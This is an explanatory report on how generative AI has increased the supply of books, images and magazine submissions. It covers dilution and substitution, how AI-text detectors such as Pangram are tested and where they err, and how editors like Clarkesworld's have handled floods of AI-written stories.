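# Generative AI and the flooding of creative and publishing markets: the evidence

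## What does it mean to flood a creative market?

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures or sound in answer to a short written request. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, such software has made stories, books and images very cheap to produce, and the places that sell or select creative work have received far more of it. *Flooding* means a rapid increase in the number of works on offer because AI has made them cheap to produce. The word does not imply harm. Whether the extra works reduce writers' and illustrators' income, or leave readers unable to find a good book, is a separate question that depends a good deal on how creative work reaches buyers.

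### Two routes to a buyer

Traditionally, a novelist sends a manuscript to a publisher, or a band sends a recording to a label, and most are rejected. The Harvard economist Caves (2006), in *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, says would-be artists are in chronic excess supply, partly because they like the work enough to do it for less than they could earn elsewhere. Publishers and labels therefore act as gatekeepers, rationing what an artist cannot easily supply alone, such as editing, printing and promotion.

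Waldfogel and Reimers (2012) explain in *Storming the Gatekeepers* that a traditional publisher bought the rights to a book, usually for a five-figure advance, then edited, printed and promoted it, shipped it to shops and usually paid to ship the unsold copies back. On a $26 hardback in 2010, the publisher took in $13. Of that, $3.90 went to the author, $3.25 to printing, storage and shipping, $1 to marketing and 80 cents to design, typesetting and editing. Before any of this spending starts, an editor has to read the manuscript, and editors' time is scarce.

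The newer route has no such gatekeeper. After Amazon launched its Kindle e-reader in 2007, authors could upload a book to its self-publishing arm and offer it to every Kindle owner. As of 2012, they kept 70 percent of the price, less a delivery fee. Stock image marketplaces, which license ready-made pictures to businesses and journalists, also accept work from almost anyone. Listing a work on these platforms costs almost nothing, but there are few places at the top of a results page or on a bestseller list, and buyers spend only a few minutes looking. On the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, a search for "road rage" covers a catalogue of almost half a billion images and videos.

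Few venues are pure examples of either route. The stock marketplace checks every submission for technical quality and tries to keep out near-duplicates. Amazon limits the number of books an author may upload in a day, as Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) note in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*.

Self-publishing on Amazon let authors avoid the publisher's outlay, but they still had to write the book. AI reduces that work. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a service that now promises a fully formatted book in under 30 minutes. Making pictures has also become easier. A photographer might once have travelled to a location, hired people and obtained permissions, whereas an AI user tries out different prompts and tidies up the result with ordinary editing software. The time a person needs to read a submission or look through a page of search results has not fallen to match. Extra submissions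 therefore pile up where editors choose what to publish, while on platforms where anyone can list their work, the additional books and pictures go on sale.

### What digitization had already shown

People worried about floods well before AI. *Digitization of Media Industries* (Conversable Economist, 2017) summarizes the gloomy forecast for digital media, which was that piracy would ruin good producers and low-cost ones would fill the market with "drivel and trash". Part of the forecast came true, as worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by 70 percent after 1999. But the number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008, and buyers wanted many of them.

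The explanation rests on the screenwriter William Goldman's remark that "nobody knows anything" about which films will succeed. If a record label could predict exactly how each song would sell, it would release only the profitable ones. When costs fell, it would add more songs, but they would all be less popular than any it had already released, so buyers would gain very little. If the label is mostly guessing, however, some of the songs it used to turn down would have been hits, and when costs fall those songs are released along with unpopular ones.

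In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) estimated demand from sales of digital songs in 17 countries in 2011. They then forecast how promising each of that year's new songs in the United States would have looked before release, using information such as the artist's past sales and the record label. The forecasts explained only about a third of the variation in how appealing the songs proved to be. They also simulated removing two-thirds of the new songs from the market and calculated the loss in consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. The loss was $10.09 million when they removed the songs with the worst forecasts and $0.51 million when they removed the songs that actually sold worst.

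So the gain from letting in unpromising songs was nearly 20 times what it would have been if labels had predicted success perfectly and left out only the least successful songs. That ratio hardly changes with different assumptions about how readily one song replaces another, but it depends heavily on how well labels can forecast. The dollar amounts are tiny compared with that year's $7 billion in music sales, mainly because buyers could still choose from about two million older songs. *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel, 2022) later reported ratios of about 13 for television, 9 for books and 4 for films, whose success is easier to predict. The figure for books is rough because it relies on bestseller lists alone and on an assumption that 1,500 of the bestselling titles would have existed without digitization.

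*From Publishers to Self-Publishing* (2016) argued that the growing supply of books made it harder for readers to find good ones, and that the problem had shifted from too few books to books of unknown quality. Bowker, a firm that tracks new titles, had counted 235,000 self-published books in 2011, up from 61,000 in 2006. Readers seem to have coped with the increase. By 2013, books that began as self-published accounted for a tenth of bestseller listings, and almost a third in romantic fiction, according to Waldfogel and Reimers (2015) in *Storming the gatekeepers*.

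This may not fully apply to AI, because AI changes the writing itself, which cheap distribution did not. If AI books were all poor in much the same way, a million of them would contain no hidden hits. Reimers and Waldfogel consider an intermediate case, in which there are more books but their average quality is lower. (By "quality" they mean whatever induces people to buy a book, not critical merit.) They compare 200,000 books from before AI with a million books whose average quality is half a standard deviation lower. The quality of a book at the 95th percentile falls from 1.64 to 1.14 on their scale. The 10,000th-best book, however, improves from 1.64 to 1.83, because there are five times as many books.

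The improvement does not extend to the highest-ranked books. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate it with the 200th-best book, but by their numbers that book should be very slightly worse (3.04 against 3.09), with gains starting at around the 700th. Extra volume of this kind helps a reader who wants plenty of decent books more than one who wants only the very best.

Digitization's effect on creative workers' earnings is less clear. Waldfogel's analysis of US tax data found that the number of self-employed people in the creative industries doubled between 1997 and 2016, from about half a million to a million. Their total earnings rose from about $16 billion to $24 billion, but their average earnings fell from $30,000 to about $24,000. In a separate household survey, earnings in the middle and at the top of the creative occupations held steady, and only those at the bottom fell. The same pattern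 would appear if many people with small incomes had joined and nobody already working had lost anything. This would be a *mix shift*, a change in an average that comes only from a change in what is being averaged, which is easy to mistake for a loss. Waldfogel treats the evidence for this explanation as suggestive because the survey does not follow individuals.

### Dilution, substitution and plain competition

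*Dilution* is a fall in sales, attention or pay per existing work that happens when the number of works grows faster than the market. The U.S. Copyright Office backed this idea in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in May 2025, after publishers and creators' groups had urged it to and Meta and Google had opposed the idea. US law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", which courts judge partly by the copying's effect on the market for the original. The Office argued that when an AI company copies books to train its software, this effect should include dilution, meaning that an author's books would face more rivals for each sale and be harder for readers to find. For example, it said that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, human authors will probably sell fewer of theirs.

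The Office was describing a risk, and it did not measure one. It relied largely on comments from creators and rights-holders, along with a criminal case in which a man allegedly collected more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. Streaming services pay from a shared pool, so that money came out of other musicians' royalties. (The fake listening did the damage there, so the case says little about AI songs that have real listeners.)

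*Substitution* happens when a buyer uses AI output, including output they generate themselves, in place of a particular human work or job. It can happen without a flood. For example, a café owner might generate a menu illustration instead of hiring an illustrator, even if no AI images are for sale.

*Ordinary competition* covers losses to other human creators, or to changes in taste, price or demand, that would have happened without AI. The advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks dilution is just ordinary competition under a new name. In *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*, it points out that creative writing classes, good digital cameras and the home recording program GarageBand also put rival works on the market, and that copyright has never protected anyone from too much competition. This argument is about what the law should count, but it is also mostly right about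 how sales are lost. An author who loses a sale to another romance novel loses the same amount of money whether a person or a program wrote that novel. AI changes why the rival book exists and how many rivals can arrive in a year.

The line between dilution and substitution is also blurry. Creative works come in what Caves calls "infinite variety", with many close substitutes for any one of them. A reader who picks an AI romance has passed over some human romance, which is a substitution. When many readers do this across many titles, no author can identify the book that took the sale, and those small substitutions make up most of dilution. The two terms differ in cause and scale more than in kind. However, authors can also lose sales without any substitution, when buyers get tired of searching and buy less of everything.

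*Crowd-out* is a market-wide fall in the amount of work human creators produce or offer after AI-made work arrives. Their incomes may not change in the same way. *Market expansion* occurs when sales of AI-made work add to total sales instead of replacing sales of human work.

### The same 200 books, four ways

In a hypothetical small market, readers spend $10,000 a year on 100 books, all by human authors, so the average book earns $100. Then 200 AI-made books arrive. Here are four things that could happen next.

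| Case | Total spending | Spent on AI books | Average, all 300 books | Average, human books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nobody buys the AI books | $10,000 | $0 | $33 | $100 |
| (b) AI books take 12% of sales | $10,000 | $1,200 | $33 | $88 |
| (c) Nobody buys them, but searching becomes tiresome | $9,000 | $0 | $30 | $90 |
| (d) AI books bring in new spending | $11,500 | $1,500 | $38 | $100 |

In case (a), average revenue per book drops by two-thirds only because the mix of books has changed, and no author loses any income. Waldfogel makes the general point that new works buyers don't find appealing neither take demand from existing works nor benefit buyers much. Works that never sell are also normal in these markets. In Goldberg and Lam's data, 73 percent of the stock images had never sold.

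Case (b) is dilution through many small substitutions. Human authors lose an average of $12 a book, while the readers who chose AI books presumably liked something about them, perhaps the price. The average could mean that every author lost $12, or that a dozen authors lost their entire $100 and the other 88 lost nothing.

In case (c), AI books harm human authors without selling a copy. Goldberg and Lam explain how this can happen in a model where searching for a work takes effort and buyers can't tell in advance what they will find. If AI makes production cheap enough and the results are poor enough, the market becomes congested, some buyers stop coming, and total sales shrink. This harm would not be visible in the AI books' sales alone. The same model can also produce case (d), in which the new works add enough variety, or are good enough, to attract more buyers and expand the market.

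Crowd-out can make the figures even more misleading. Suppose that in case (b) ten authors stop writing because $88 is too little, while readers still spend $8,800 on human books. The remaining 90 books now earn about $98 each, so average income has almost recovered even though ten authors have left the market.

The number of new books is identical in all four cases, so a count of new works cannot show harm. New ebook releases on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, the same proportion as in this example, and that increase is compatible with any row of the table. Average revenue per book cannot show harm either, since it is $33 both in case (a), where human authors lose nothing, and in case (b), where they lose 12 percent. Distinguishing those two cases requires figures for the human books alone, and attributing a drop in those figures to AI requires a comparison with a market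 that AI did not reach.

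## How can AI-made work be counted?

Researchers need to know which books people wrote before they can measure what those books earn. They can count AI-made work in four ways: using labels that platforms require, surveys of creators, growth in releases above the earlier trend, or software that classifies text. The results can differ a lot, partly because the methods count different things.

### Labels and surveys

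Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated content when they upload a book, but not AI assistance. Reimers and Waldfogel note that Amazon does not show these declarations to customers, so outside researchers cannot count them. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published novels sold on Amazon and found that none disclosed whether it contained AI text. Even public labels depend on authors' honesty, and authors who expect readers to avoid AI books have a reason not to disclose AI use.

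Anonymous surveys remove some of that pressure. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors by the book-recommendation service BookBub, 45 percent said they used generative AI, 48 percent said they did not and had no plans to, and 7 percent said they might in future. Of the users, 81 percent used it for research and 74 percent did not tell their readers. But "uses AI" is a very loose category that includes both authors who only ask a chatbot research questions and authors who generate whole chapters.

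A survey by the agency Gotham Ghostwriters asked about this more precisely (Publishers Weekly, 2025). About 61 percent of the writers surveyed used AI tools. Among those users, 63 percent generated text that they then edited, and only 7 percent generated text for publication. (Results of the follow-up, *A survey from Gotham Ghostwriters and Bernoff.com* (2026), are due early in 2027.) Traditional novelists are warier. In Britain, 67 percent report not using generative AI, according to the Institute for the Future of Work. Of the 258 published novelists in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 97 percent were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels.

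The bigger weakness is that surveys count authors, not books. A romance author known as "Coral Hart" reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year, but a survey would count her as one respondent. These samples also include few newcomers. Only 4 percent of BookBub's respondents had published their first book within the previous year.

### Growth above the earlier trend

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimate the AI share without asking anyone or reading any text. They attribute all growth in monthly releases since 2022 to AI:

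implied AI share = (releases now − average monthly releases in 2022) ÷ releases now

With 300,000 releases in a month now and 100,000 in 2022, the implied share is 200,000 ÷ 300,000, or 67 percent.

This assumes that human authors still publish 100,000 books a month. That is a reasonable starting point because releases were roughly flat from 2020 to mid-2022, but the true number could be higher or lower. If releases would have grown to 120,000 without AI, the true AI share is 60 percent. If instead 30,000 of the original 100,000 books now contain AI text because their authors have started using AI, the share is 77 percent. If both things happened, the share is 70 percent, and the formula looks accurate only because its two errors nearly cancel out. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the implied share was close to the share their detection software found, which they took as a sign that the software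 is accurate. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a test on books of known origin.

The formula also depends on an accurate count of releases. Many self-published ebooks have no ISBN, the standard number that identifies a book, so ISBN counts miss them. New ISBNs fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, so applying the formula to ISBNs with 2023 as the base year would give a negative AI share.

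### How a text detector works

Both ebook studies used Pangram, a commercial detector. Its makers trained a neural network on human writing, AI writing and human text that AI models had edited to various degrees. The detector splits a document into passages and labels each one (Pangram, 2026). The version that Chakrabarty and colleagues used scores text from 0 to 1. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) classifies scores up to 0.25 as human, 0.25 to 0.5 as lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderately AI-assisted, and anything higher as AI.

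*Detected AI text* is text that detection software classifies as written wholly or partly by AI. The classification can be wrong, so it does not prove a text's origin. A false positive is human text that the software flags, and a false negative is AI text that it misses. Raising the score needed to flag a text reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, including 1,000 excerpts from novels, and on AI counterparts of similar length. Pangram flagged none of the human novel excerpts and missed none of the AI ones. RoBERTa, an open-source detector, flagged 53 percent of the human excerpts, so one detector's count can differ greatly from another's. The novels were pre-2000 works from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They differ greatly from current self-published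 romance, and a detector's makers could easily have trained on them.

The research group Epoch AI used newer writing to test the detectors available in June 2026. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI, 165 of them fiction, and caught all 297 AI passages written from a simple prompt. When Epoch AI gave the AI models five passages by a real author and asked them to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10 percent of the imitations, but only one of 99 in fiction. The human fiction came from 33 authors, too few to rule out a problem that affects, say, one writer in 50. In Pangram's own, much larger tests, Masrour and colleagues report false positives in 0.01 percent of 10,495 long pieces of creative writing and 0.49 percent of poems.

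AI text that detectors miss looks like a bigger problem than human text they wrongly flag. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of AI models rewrite scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. The detector Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI. It missed 6.5 percent of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8 percent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. These rates don't carry over to novels, and Epoch AI found scientific text the hardest to classify. But the variation between models matters for any count over time, because if writers switch to a model whose text the detector tends to miss, detected AI text falls even though actual use stays the same.

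Some authors may also use "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram performed well against one of these. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) ran AI-written abstracts through another, and Pangram missed more than 96 percent of them. The company says its newer version 4 catches 98.83 percent of AI text reworded by 13 humanizers, The Decoder reports.

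Newer versions of Pangram have done well in independent tests. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), version 4.1 caught 96.7 percent of fully AI documents with no false positives. But the scan of the novels used version 3, which the company retired on September 30, 2026, so outside researchers can no longer repeat it with the same software.

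### Previews, whole books and cutoffs

Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews through Pangram and counted a book as AI if Pangram did not classify its preview as fully human. Their treatment of mixed cases hardly affects the total, because Pangram classified only 4.94 percent of the books as partly AI. The shortness of the preview matters more, because a book counts as human if its author wrote the opening and generated the rest, and as AI if its author generated only the prologue.

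Chakrabarty and colleagues scanned entire books, leaving out pages such as the contents and acknowledgements. A book's score is the percentage of its windows with any label other than "Human Written". They put books with no flagged windows in a "no AI text" group, those up to 25 percent in a "light" group and the rest in a "substantial" group. The cutoff makes a large difference to the count:

| A book counts as AI if the flagged share of its windows is | Share of the 14,419 novels |
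|---|---|
| above 0% | 37.1% |
| above 10% | 24.9% |
| above 25% | 20.0% |
| above 50% | 15.0% |

The 25 percent line is a convention, and the AI share of the same books, scanned with the same software, ranges from 15 to 37 percent depending on where the line is set. A lightly assisted window also counts as much as a fully generated one, so a novel that an author wrote and then polished throughout with AI could score 100 percent.

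These figures are not directly comparable with Reimers and Waldfogel's, which exceed 60 percent during 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel's sample covers every category of ebook, including nonfiction such as travel guides. The novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample go back to January 2023, and they excluded those that had hardly sold.

### Many chances for a false flag

Scanning a whole book gives the software many chances to make a mistake. Suppose each passage of a human-written book has a 0.04 percent chance of a false flag, and the errors are independent. A book of 300 passages then has a chance of 1 − 0.9996³⁰⁰, or about 11 percent, of getting at least one false flag. For a book twice as long, the chance is about 21 percent.

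Chakrabarty and colleagues cite 0.04 percent as Pangram's overall false-positive rate. At the 0.01 percent rate for long creative writing, about 3 percent of human books would be flagged. But any non-human label counts against a book, and Pangram reported that 0.16 percent of human essays received one, mostly "lightly AI-assisted", compared with 0.0064 percent labeled "fully AI-generated". At 0.16 percent per passage, 38 percent of human books would be flagged. The published rates are for whole documents, not individual passages, so these calculations show how quickly errors can add up, not how many books Pangram misclassified.

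Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, checked detectors on university applications from before ChatGPT. False positives were more common per applicant than per essay, because each applicant had submitted several essays that could be wrongly flagged. The rate rose much further when "mixed" labels counted as AI. With Pangram's "AI" label alone, only 0.3 percent of applicants were wrongly flagged.

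Errors are rarely independent, so false flags build up more slowly than they otherwise would. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors of their own, each with a 1 percent false-positive rate. If the errors had been independent, at least one detector would have flagged about 21 percent of human abstracts, but only 11.9 percent were flagged because some abstracts set off several detectors. A novelist's habits could likewise produce clusters of false flags, so fewer human books would be affected but each would have more flags.

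A single false flag is therefore enough to move a human-written book from the zero-flag category to the "light" group, and long books are the most likely to move. In the sample, 62.9 percent of novels had no flags and 17.1 percent were in the light group. If the illustrative false-flag rate of 11 percent were right, about 71 percent of the novels would be human-written, and nearly half of the light group would be misclassified. The true error is probably smaller, because books with no flags had nearly 100 percent of sales in early 2023, which would be unlikely if one human-written novel in nine had a false flag. Random error is much less likely to put human-written books in the substantial group, since a book of 300 passages would need more than 75 false flags to enter it.

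### Assisted or generated?

Amazon treats text as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If the author wrote the draft and AI rephrased it, the book is only AI-assisted. The two finished texts might look much the same, because the distinction depends on who wrote the first draft, which the text doesn't record.

Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the prose of abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals and 64 percent of the improved versions, although every idea in them came from the human authors. The researchers told the model to rewrite the text, so simple grammar correction might produce fewer flags. Pangram tries to grade such cases with its "lightly" and "moderately" assisted labels, but these grade the wording. They can't show who invented the plot or how many versions of a scene the author rejected.

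Many working writers fall in this middle ground. Most AI users in the Gotham survey generated text and then edited it. One respondent to BookBub's survey described letting AI produce a first draft and taking over "as the author from there". Anyone counting "AI books" has to decide whether to include that author's work.

### The dispute over *Daggermouth*

Chakrabarty and colleagues did not name any books, but on July 27, 2026, *The Atlantic* reported that one of the books they had flagged was *Daggermouth*, a bestselling, originally self-published novel by H. M. Wolfe. Warner's *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI—and It Shows* says a traditional publisher was due to release the hardcover the next day. The book had reportedly scored 60 percent. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt*, the *Atlantic* article quoted the computer scientist Mohit Iyyer,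 who called such a score "almost statistically impossible" for an entirely human-written book, but also acknowledged that there was "no definitive proof" that Wolfe had used AI.

Wolfe denies using AI. Readers on TikTok defended her, and one said her publisher supported her too. They objected that the detection software makes mistakes and that an accusation can damage a career whether or not it is true. One romance writer pointed out that a book can feel familiar without feeling artificial, since romance readers want familiar plots.

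Iyyer is right that random errors could not plausibly add up to 60 percent. A consistent error, where the software misclassifies one writer's style throughout a book, is harder to rule out. Tests on fiction have found little sign of it, but there are anecdotes. In *The $2.5 Million Question*, Niumata describes the newsletter writer Kathleen Schmidt, whose work scored 80 percent although she says she wrote every word.

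The chance that a flagged book is human also depends on how common AI text is. A false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 means that one human book in 10,000 gets a flag, not that a flagged book has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human, as the romance-community owner behind veryfineprint put it in *Scanning for Pangram errors*. If a fifth of novels contain substantial AI text and the software catches them all, about one flagged novel in 2,500 is human. If only one author in 1,000 uses AI, about one flagged novel in 11 is human. Self-published fiction is closer to the first case, so a high score is fairly strong evidence that AI affected the wording.

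The score is much weaker evidence about what the author did. When the publisher Hachette pulled another novel, *Shy Girl*, over similar suspicions, its author denied using AI and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, Northeastern University reports. A score cannot settle such a dispute or distinguish a generated chapter from one that the author wrote and an AI tool reworded. Drafts, revision histories and the author's own account of the work would be better evidence. Wrongly classifying a novel could end its author's career, even though one such error makes no difference to the results of a study of 14,419 books.

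## What happened to magazines and publishers that read submissions?

Editors at science fiction magazines read stories from anyone who sends one, so they saw AI-written work arrive within months of ChatGPT's release. Some editors counted these submissions, relying mainly on their own judgement of each story rather than a detector's score.

### Clarkesworld

*Clarkesworld* is an online magazine that Neil Clarke started in 2006. It normally receives about 1,100 stories a month, according to *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers* (Burke, 2024). During the pandemic, Clarke saw a small number of plagiarized stories, some disguised with rewording software, and banned the people responsible. A reader's estimates from Clarke's graph, given in *One path for science fiction submissions?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), show fewer than 20 cases a month until October 2022, then 50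 in December, about 115 in January and nearly 350 by mid-February.

Clarke (2023), in *A Concerning Trend*, reported that 38 percent of February's submissions had so far ended in bans, a figure that includes plagiarism as well as chatbot stories. On February 20 he closed the magazine to new submissions. In a radio interview, WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023), he put the month's totals at 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones. At that pace the magazine would have received about 980 legitimate stories over the whole month, not far below normal, so human writers were still submitting and the AI stories added to the total.

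Clarke reopened in mid-March with a new screening system and has since banned thousands of people. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counted 14,805 submissions in 2025, or 1,233 a month, about 130 a month more than in 2024. Stories that he found suspicious, but was not certain enough about to ban anyone, also rose by about 130 a month, so the number of other submissions was roughly flat.

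Clarke's count of 14,805 submissions excludes every AI story that led to a ban, so it can't show how many AI stories arrived. The count would also rise if he needed to be surer before banning people, even if the submissions didn't change. A secondhand estimate in Post Alley's *The Big Sort* (2024) puts AI stories at about half of 1,500 to 2,500 monthly submissions. That would leave 750 to 1,250 others, which fits the roughly 1,100 a month that Clarke counted for 2024, but his annual figures can't confirm the estimate because they leave out the bans. There is no full count for 2026 yet.

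According to Clarke, the early waves of submissions were entirely AI-generated and came from outside the United States. More of the stories are now only partly generated, and the United States has become the main source. Partly generated stories are harder to identify with certainty, which may be why the suspicious category grew.

### Who was hit, and who wasn't

*Asimov's Science Fiction* had a smaller surge. It usually receives about 700 stories a month. In *CHAT GPT and Me* (2024), its editor, Sheila Williams, reports receiving 712 in December 2022, 899 in January 2023 and 1,088 in February. She reads all of them herself and buys about six a month. She did not count the AI stories separately, but if they accounted for the whole increase, there were nearly 400 in February.

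Clarke attributes the pattern to people following online lists of ways to make quick money with ChatGPT. The lists favored magazines that paid well and were always open to submissions. *Clarkesworld* paid 12 cents a word, so a 4,000-word story would earn $480, and a chatbot could write one in minutes. (The rate is now 14 cents, according to The Grinder, a directory of fiction markets.) As far as Clarke knew, none of these stories had any hope of selling. He thinks the people making money are those who make the advice videos. They earn from views and courses whether or not their followers ever sell a story, so rejecting the stories does nothing to discourage the video makers.

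Clarke (2023) noted in *The Stormy Age of SFF Magazines* that magazines that open only occasionally were mostly spared at first. Romie Stott, an editor at the online magazine *Strange Horizons*, reported no big spike in February 2023. But the magazine was then closed to general fiction and reading only poetry and stories from a limited group of writers, so it was an unlikely target.

*Diabolical Plots* is a better test because it takes general fiction during a short window and publishes its totals. Steffen reports in *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)* that 1,397 writers submitted in January 2021, when each could send two stories. With a limit of one story each, the magazine received 1,451 submissions in July 2023 and a little over 1,300 a year later, so there was no surge in that period. The total then rose to 1,797 in July 2025. Steffen doesn't attribute the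 increase to AI, and it could have happened because more people had heard of the magazine.

By 2025, short submission windows offered little protection. *Uncanny* received 2,800 stories in two weeks in August and September that year. Its editorial, *The Uncanny Valley*, calls AI "a big reason" for the number. The editor does not use AI detectors, had not yet blocked anyone and gave no earlier total for comparison, so the AI share is unknown.

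There is even less data on book publishing. *Agents and Publishers Confront AI Use in Submissions* (Friedman) quotes the founder of Microcosm Publishing, a small press, as saying it receives AI-generated material every day. In *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI* (Dorn, 2026), two literary agents said they were getting more of it. Several British agencies have added rules against AI, according to *News for Emerging Authors February 2026* (The Bookseller, 2026). AI submissions are evidently common, but none of these reports gives a before-and-after count.

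### What a free submission costs

Sending a story to a magazine is usually free, but someone has to spend time reading it. Magazines don't buy more stories just because they receive more. Most have a fixed number of pages or a fixed budget, though *Clarkesworld* has no monthly limit on acceptances. Even an AI story that nobody would publish is therefore a burden, first of all on the editor who has to read it.

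Suppose a magazine receives 1,100 genuine stories and 500 AI stories a month, and a reader needs two minutes to reject each one. This ignores the longer time promising stories take. Suppose also that it can use a filter that catches 90 percent of the AI stories and wrongly catches 2 percent of the genuine ones.

| Situation | Stories in main queue | Stories in separate queue | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
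| No AI stories | 1,100 | 0 | 37 hours |
| AI stories mixed in | 1,600 | 0 | 53 hours |
| Filter moves suspicious stories to a separate queue | 1,128 | 472 | 53 hours |
| Same, but suspicious stories take five minutes each | 1,128 | 472 | 77 hours |

The AI stories add about 17 hours of work. The filter doesn't save any of that time if a person still reads everything, but it brings the main queue almost back to its normal length. Clarke uses his own filter this way and compares it to a pressure valve. His volunteers and staff read the main queue, while he alone reads the suspicious stories. If he decides the filter was wrong about a story, he returns it to the main queue, and he has published some of these.

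The last row may be the most realistic, because deciding whether a person wrote a story can take much longer than rejecting a bad one. The Scottish magazine Extra Teeth (2026) says its readers spend far more time on suspected AI work than on human work. It receives 600 to 1,000 submissions in each two-week call, for 16 places in an issue. Only three people work regular hours there, each for six hours a week, so they have 36 hours during the call for everything the magazine does. Spending two minutes on each of 1,000 submissions would take about 33 of those hours. The magazine also pays two guest readers per issue, but says it can't afford to have them read AI work.

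Mistaken bans also harm unknown writers. If the magazine in the example wrongly bans writers over 0.5 percent of genuine stories, that is five or six people a month, or 66 a year. About 99 percent of its bans would still be correct. *Asimov's* buys roughly six of every 700 submissions. At that rate, those 66 stories would have produced less than one sale, so the immediate loss is small. But a ban also blocks everything the writer would have sent later. An established author can probably get a mistaken ban reversed by emailing someone they know, which a first-time writer can't do.

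Clarke bans people only when he is certain. If he is 99 percent sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for extra scrutiny. He says he sees no sign in his data that false alarms have affected which stories he buys, and that the worst result is a delay of up to a couple of weeks. This is reassuring about the mistakes he found and corrected, but he can't account for any he never noticed.

### Who loses from the defenses

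A submission fee would deter people who send stories in bulk. Many literary magazines charge about $3, and Burke says they had mostly escaped the flood as of 2024. Science fiction editors dislike fees because writers who live in poorer countries or have little money would drop out. The fees would be significant for other writers too. If *Asimov's* charged $3 for each of the 700 stories it usually receives a month, writers would pay a total of $2,100 for six sales, or $350 a sale. That is about as much as a writer earns for a 4,000-word story, which brings in $320 to $400 at 8 to 10 cents a word. Accepting only paper submissions has similar drawbacks and also excludes some disabled writers.

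Some magazines limit their editors' workload with short submission windows and caps. In 2025, Strange Horizons closed its general fiction call after 1,000 stories. The call opened at 9 a.m. UTC, which is 5 a.m. in New York, and writers who could not submit promptly risked missing it. Under a cap, AI-written stories can also take up places even if none is good enough to publish. If 300 of the first 1,000 were AI-written, up to 300 human writers would lose the chance to be read.

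Invitation lists are the most effective defense, but they are also the worst for new writers. Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) describes editors moving towards trusted sources after a wave of indefinite closures. In 2023 Clarke expected some magazines to also consider blocking whole regions, because so much of the spam came from a few places. That would have shut out honest writers there. Such a block would also miss much of the spam now, because the United States has become the largest source of AI submissions to *Clarkesworld*.

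Asking writers to declare AI use mostly catches those who answer honestly. One agent Friedman interviewed uses a form that automatically blocks anyone who says AI created part of the submission. It had stopped about 25 queries, but a blocked writer can resubmit with a different answer.

In August 2026, 24 Chinese literary magazines announced that they would permanently ban anyone caught submitting AI writing and share the names with one another. 澎湃新闻's *24家文学刊物联合声明* (2026) reports that the ban also covers using AI to polish or rewrite a text. The magazines plan to use both human reviewers and detection software, and they say AI work takes space from grassroots authors. A single wrong decision about a writer who used AI only to tidy the prose, or not at all, would therefore close all 24 magazines to that writer.

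Strange Horizons has chosen to do very little about AI submissions. It trusts writers unless there is good reason not to, and Stott would rather let some cheats through than turn away honest writers. This policy protects newcomers from false accusations, but a human writer loses a place whenever the magazine accepts an AI story.

### *Shy Girl* and the stories that got through

For the first few years, editors said AI-written stories would not be accepted. In February 2023 Clarke told Prakash (2023), in *'Out-of-hand' flood of ChatGPT-like A.I.-generated stories*, that people sending him such stories had "absolutely no hope" of selling them to him, and Williams called every AI submission she had seen dreadful. They were probably right about those stories. But editors can only judge the AI stories they recognize, and they would have counted any that fooled them as human-written.

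The best-known failure involved Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*. Ballard, who denies using AI, first self-published it, and it topped Amazon's horror chart in spring 2025. At least one Reddit user suspected AI that May. Dorn reports that Wildfire, one of Hachette's British imprints, bought the book from Ballard without an agent and published it in November. Orbit, another Hachette imprint, was preparing an American edition. In March 2026 the *New York Times* presented Hachette with evidence that AI had written much of the novel, and the company canceled the American edition, according to Somers (2026), in *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated*.

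Selection failed here whether or not Ballard used AI. If she did, two imprints missed it in a book that uses the word "sharp" more than 180 times. If she didn't, Hachette bought a novel and then dropped it because it could not vouch for how it was written. Wildfire had picked a book that was already selling, so the failure was not caused by too many submissions. The book's place on the bestseller chart had replaced part of an agent's job, which is to read a manuscript closely before a publisher sees it. An anonymous publishing employee told Dorn that layoffs had fallen mainly on managing editors and copy editors, the people most likely to have noticed a problem, though that is one person's account.

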